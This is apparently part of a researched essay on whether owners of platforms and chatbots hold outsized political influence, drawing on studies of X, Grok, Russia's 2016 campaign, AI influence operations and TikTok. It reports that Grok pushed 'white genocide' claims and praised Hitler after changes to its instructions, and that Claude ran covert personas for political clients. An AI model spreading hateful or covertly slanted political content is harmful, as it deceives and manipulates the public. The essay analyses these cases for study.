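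An owner who wants to keep people on the site still has some choice about what to promote. In the reranking experiments, showing people more or less partisan hostility made no measurable difference to how often they used X each day. Hostile political posts didn't attract more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts attracted more than other posts. Two owners with the same commercial goal could therefore run feeds with quite different political effects and possibly earn about the same amount.

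Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk took over than in the months before, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled. However, the rise began just before the sale, and the researchers didn't attribute it to any particular policy. Musk dismissed much of the staff, restored banned accounts and began selling verification badges, while some users left and others arrived. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, and a count of hateful posts doesn't show whether anyone's views changed.

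The clearest sign of an owner's advantage comes from Musk's own posts. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking of his posts by 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. No other user could have ordered this, however much they wanted attention. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic later found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after about 13 July 2024, when he endorsed Trump. A gunman shot at Trump the same day, so people had other reasons to read Musk's posts. Without X's internal records, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the ranking.

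### Owners who change what a chatbot writes

The company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's answers by editing the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

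Musk had also complained publicly about some of Grok's answers and promised to change them. In September 2025, The New York Times reported that it had asked successive versions of Grok political questions, and that by July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. Some answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

These cases show that a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it, but they don't show that readers changed their minds. Many people noticed the South African replies because they were so out of place, and probably trusted Grok less for it. The experiments in which a model argued for a partisan position or a sponsored book suggest that a subtler change could be more persuasive. The Hitler episode shows that an owner's goals don't fully determine what the system does, since the company almost certainly didn't want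 those posts.

### Russia's accounts in 2016

Musk could reach people through a platform he owned, but before the 2016 US election the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the state, had to use platforms it didn't own. Its staff ran accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign and checked which of the agency's posts had appeared in their timelines.

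Eady and colleagues estimate that at least one of the campaign's posts appeared in the timelines of about 32 million Americans over eight months. But 1% of the people in the survey accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the average user's timeline contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. These numbers measure only what appeared in a timeline, so many people may have scrolled past the posts without reading them.

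Most of the posts reached users because someone they followed had shared them. This is partly why the posts went to people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans probably intended to vote for Trump anyway.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or votes. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes and polarization, an equivalence test gave evidence against a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations, and Eady and colleagues' study could have missed an influence that small.

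The result for votes is more informative. Exposure went with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. Suppose the true shift was at the upper end, and that Twitter users, about 21% of adults, were as likely to vote as everyone else. The share of voters who switched from Clinton to Trump would be:

0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.16%

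Each of these voters moves one vote from Clinton to Trump, so his margin would grow by about 0.33 percentage points. That is less than half of his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. It is slightly more than his margin in Michigan, but he would still have won the election without Michigan.

This calculation assumes that the relationship was causal, which Eady and colleagues stress they can't establish, since nobody randomised who saw the posts. The study also covered only Twitter, not the campaign's other platforms or the theft and release of Democratic Party emails. A campaign could also succeed without persuading its readers, if the reaction to its discovery made people doubt that the election was fair.

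The result was probably weak because the agency's audience was small and mostly agreed with it already. A television network or a party leader with the same goal could have reached far more undecided people. It is unlikely that people rejected the speaker for being foreign, since most didn't know this, and even an openly Chinese label made little difference in the chatbot experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst.

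### Campaigns that use AI

AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but the companies' own reports suggest that an audience is still hard to get. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay on one platform within one community, to 6, for operations that prompt a government response or violence.

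In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 social media personas for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral.

Here the same operator used the same software to pursue different clients' political aims, much as the goals-only claim assumes. But we don't know whether it worked equally well for all of them. An AI company can see what its model wrote and often where someone posted it, but not whether readers changed their minds. The reports also cover only the operations the companies caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

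### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

It is also harder to reach people with a chatbot than with a post, because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot but may read a few words of a post as they scroll past it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured both how much chatbots persuade people and how many people will talk to one.

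In two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people, Claude was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. In the first, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points after five weeks. In the second, 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements did as well as Claude on one measure and slightly better on another. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI. In these two experiments, Claude typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study wrote in a single reply.

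Chen and colleagues then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. Another 29 wrote only one. To compare costs, the researchers divided the cost of reaching a person by the chance that it changed her position:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ effect per person reached

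For the paid chatbot conversations, this was $2.64 ÷ 0.05, or about $53. Without the $1 payment it was $74, and on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, it was $48. For unskippable YouTube ads, it was $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, from the study's later journal version.

Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because of an assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest one, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. If we use the experts' median for the advertisements, the cost becomes:

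$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

Advertisements would then cost about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot conversations. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But the chatbot's effect may also shrink outside a survey. People recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Hedrih also points out that the research setting may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would in politics.

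The number of available people is a firmer limit. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield roughly 5,500 votes if the effect were 5 points. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That might decide a close election, but Chen and colleagues think the estimate may be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

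A company whose assistant people already use doesn't have to persuade them to start a conversation. Suppose a tenants' association shows the Meta advertisement to a million voters to get them to discuss the rent cap. About 8,800 would hold a conversation, and at a 5-point effect about 440 would change their position. If a million voters instead ask their usual assistant about rents, and its owner has instructed it to argue for the cap, the same effect would change the positions of 50,000. Even with the same goal and the same model, the owner would have more than 100 times the association's influence because the conversations would happen anyway.

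The calculation overstates the owner's advantage, because some users would notice the slant, and a company that drives them away loses reach and revenue. But to close the gap, the association would still have to buy a large audience or spend years building a product that people want to use. Caring more about rents or writing better instructions wouldn't be enough.

### TikTok and ownership in law

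American law has treated the ownership of a channel as important in itself. In 2024, Congress passed a law barring companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its operation there was free of Chinese control. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, develops the feed's algorithm in China, where the law requires the company to help with government intelligence work. The US government was concerned that China could collect data on 170 million American users and secretly alter what they saw.

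In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act, but it based its decision on data collection. Laws that single out a speaker can be a disguised way to suppress what it says, so American courts often examine them very strictly. The Court held that a less demanding test was enough because TikTok had "special characteristics", namely that a foreign adversary could use its control of the platform to collect vast amounts of personal data. The government didn't have to show that China had already done so.

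The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the case first, treated the concerns about data collection and covert manipulation as compelling. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether preventing manipulation was a valid reason, because it found that Congress would have passed the act over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this restraint. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", he wrote, since publishers of all kinds make choices that readers can't see.

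His point is a legal version of the goals-only claim, because he treats a foreign-controlled company's ranking as the same kind of act as a newspaper editor's. The usual reply is that readers can leave a newspaper whose slant they dislike, but a change to a feed can be very hard to notice. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a user to detect by scrolling. Detecting the resulting shift in users' opinions took a study of thousands of people.

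The act also applied regardless of what TikTok's feed showed people, and the company could escape the prohibition only by changing who controlled it. Even with the same commercial goals as an American rival, ByteDance might have been more dangerous, because a government could order it to serve other goals. Ownership can therefore matter even if a platform's present goals are harmless, because it helps indicate whose goals the platform may have to serve later.

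President Trump delayed enforcement several times. In January 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The new company said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

During the 2024 election campaign, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 tests in which automated accounts watched either Republican or Democratic videos and then recorded what TikTok recommended. The Republican accounts received about 12% more videos that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did. Repeating the tests would show whether that gap has changed since the sale, but a change could come from the retraining, new creators or a different political season as well as from the owners' wishes. Finding out whether the feed changed anyone's opinions would take an experiment on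 real users, like the one on X.
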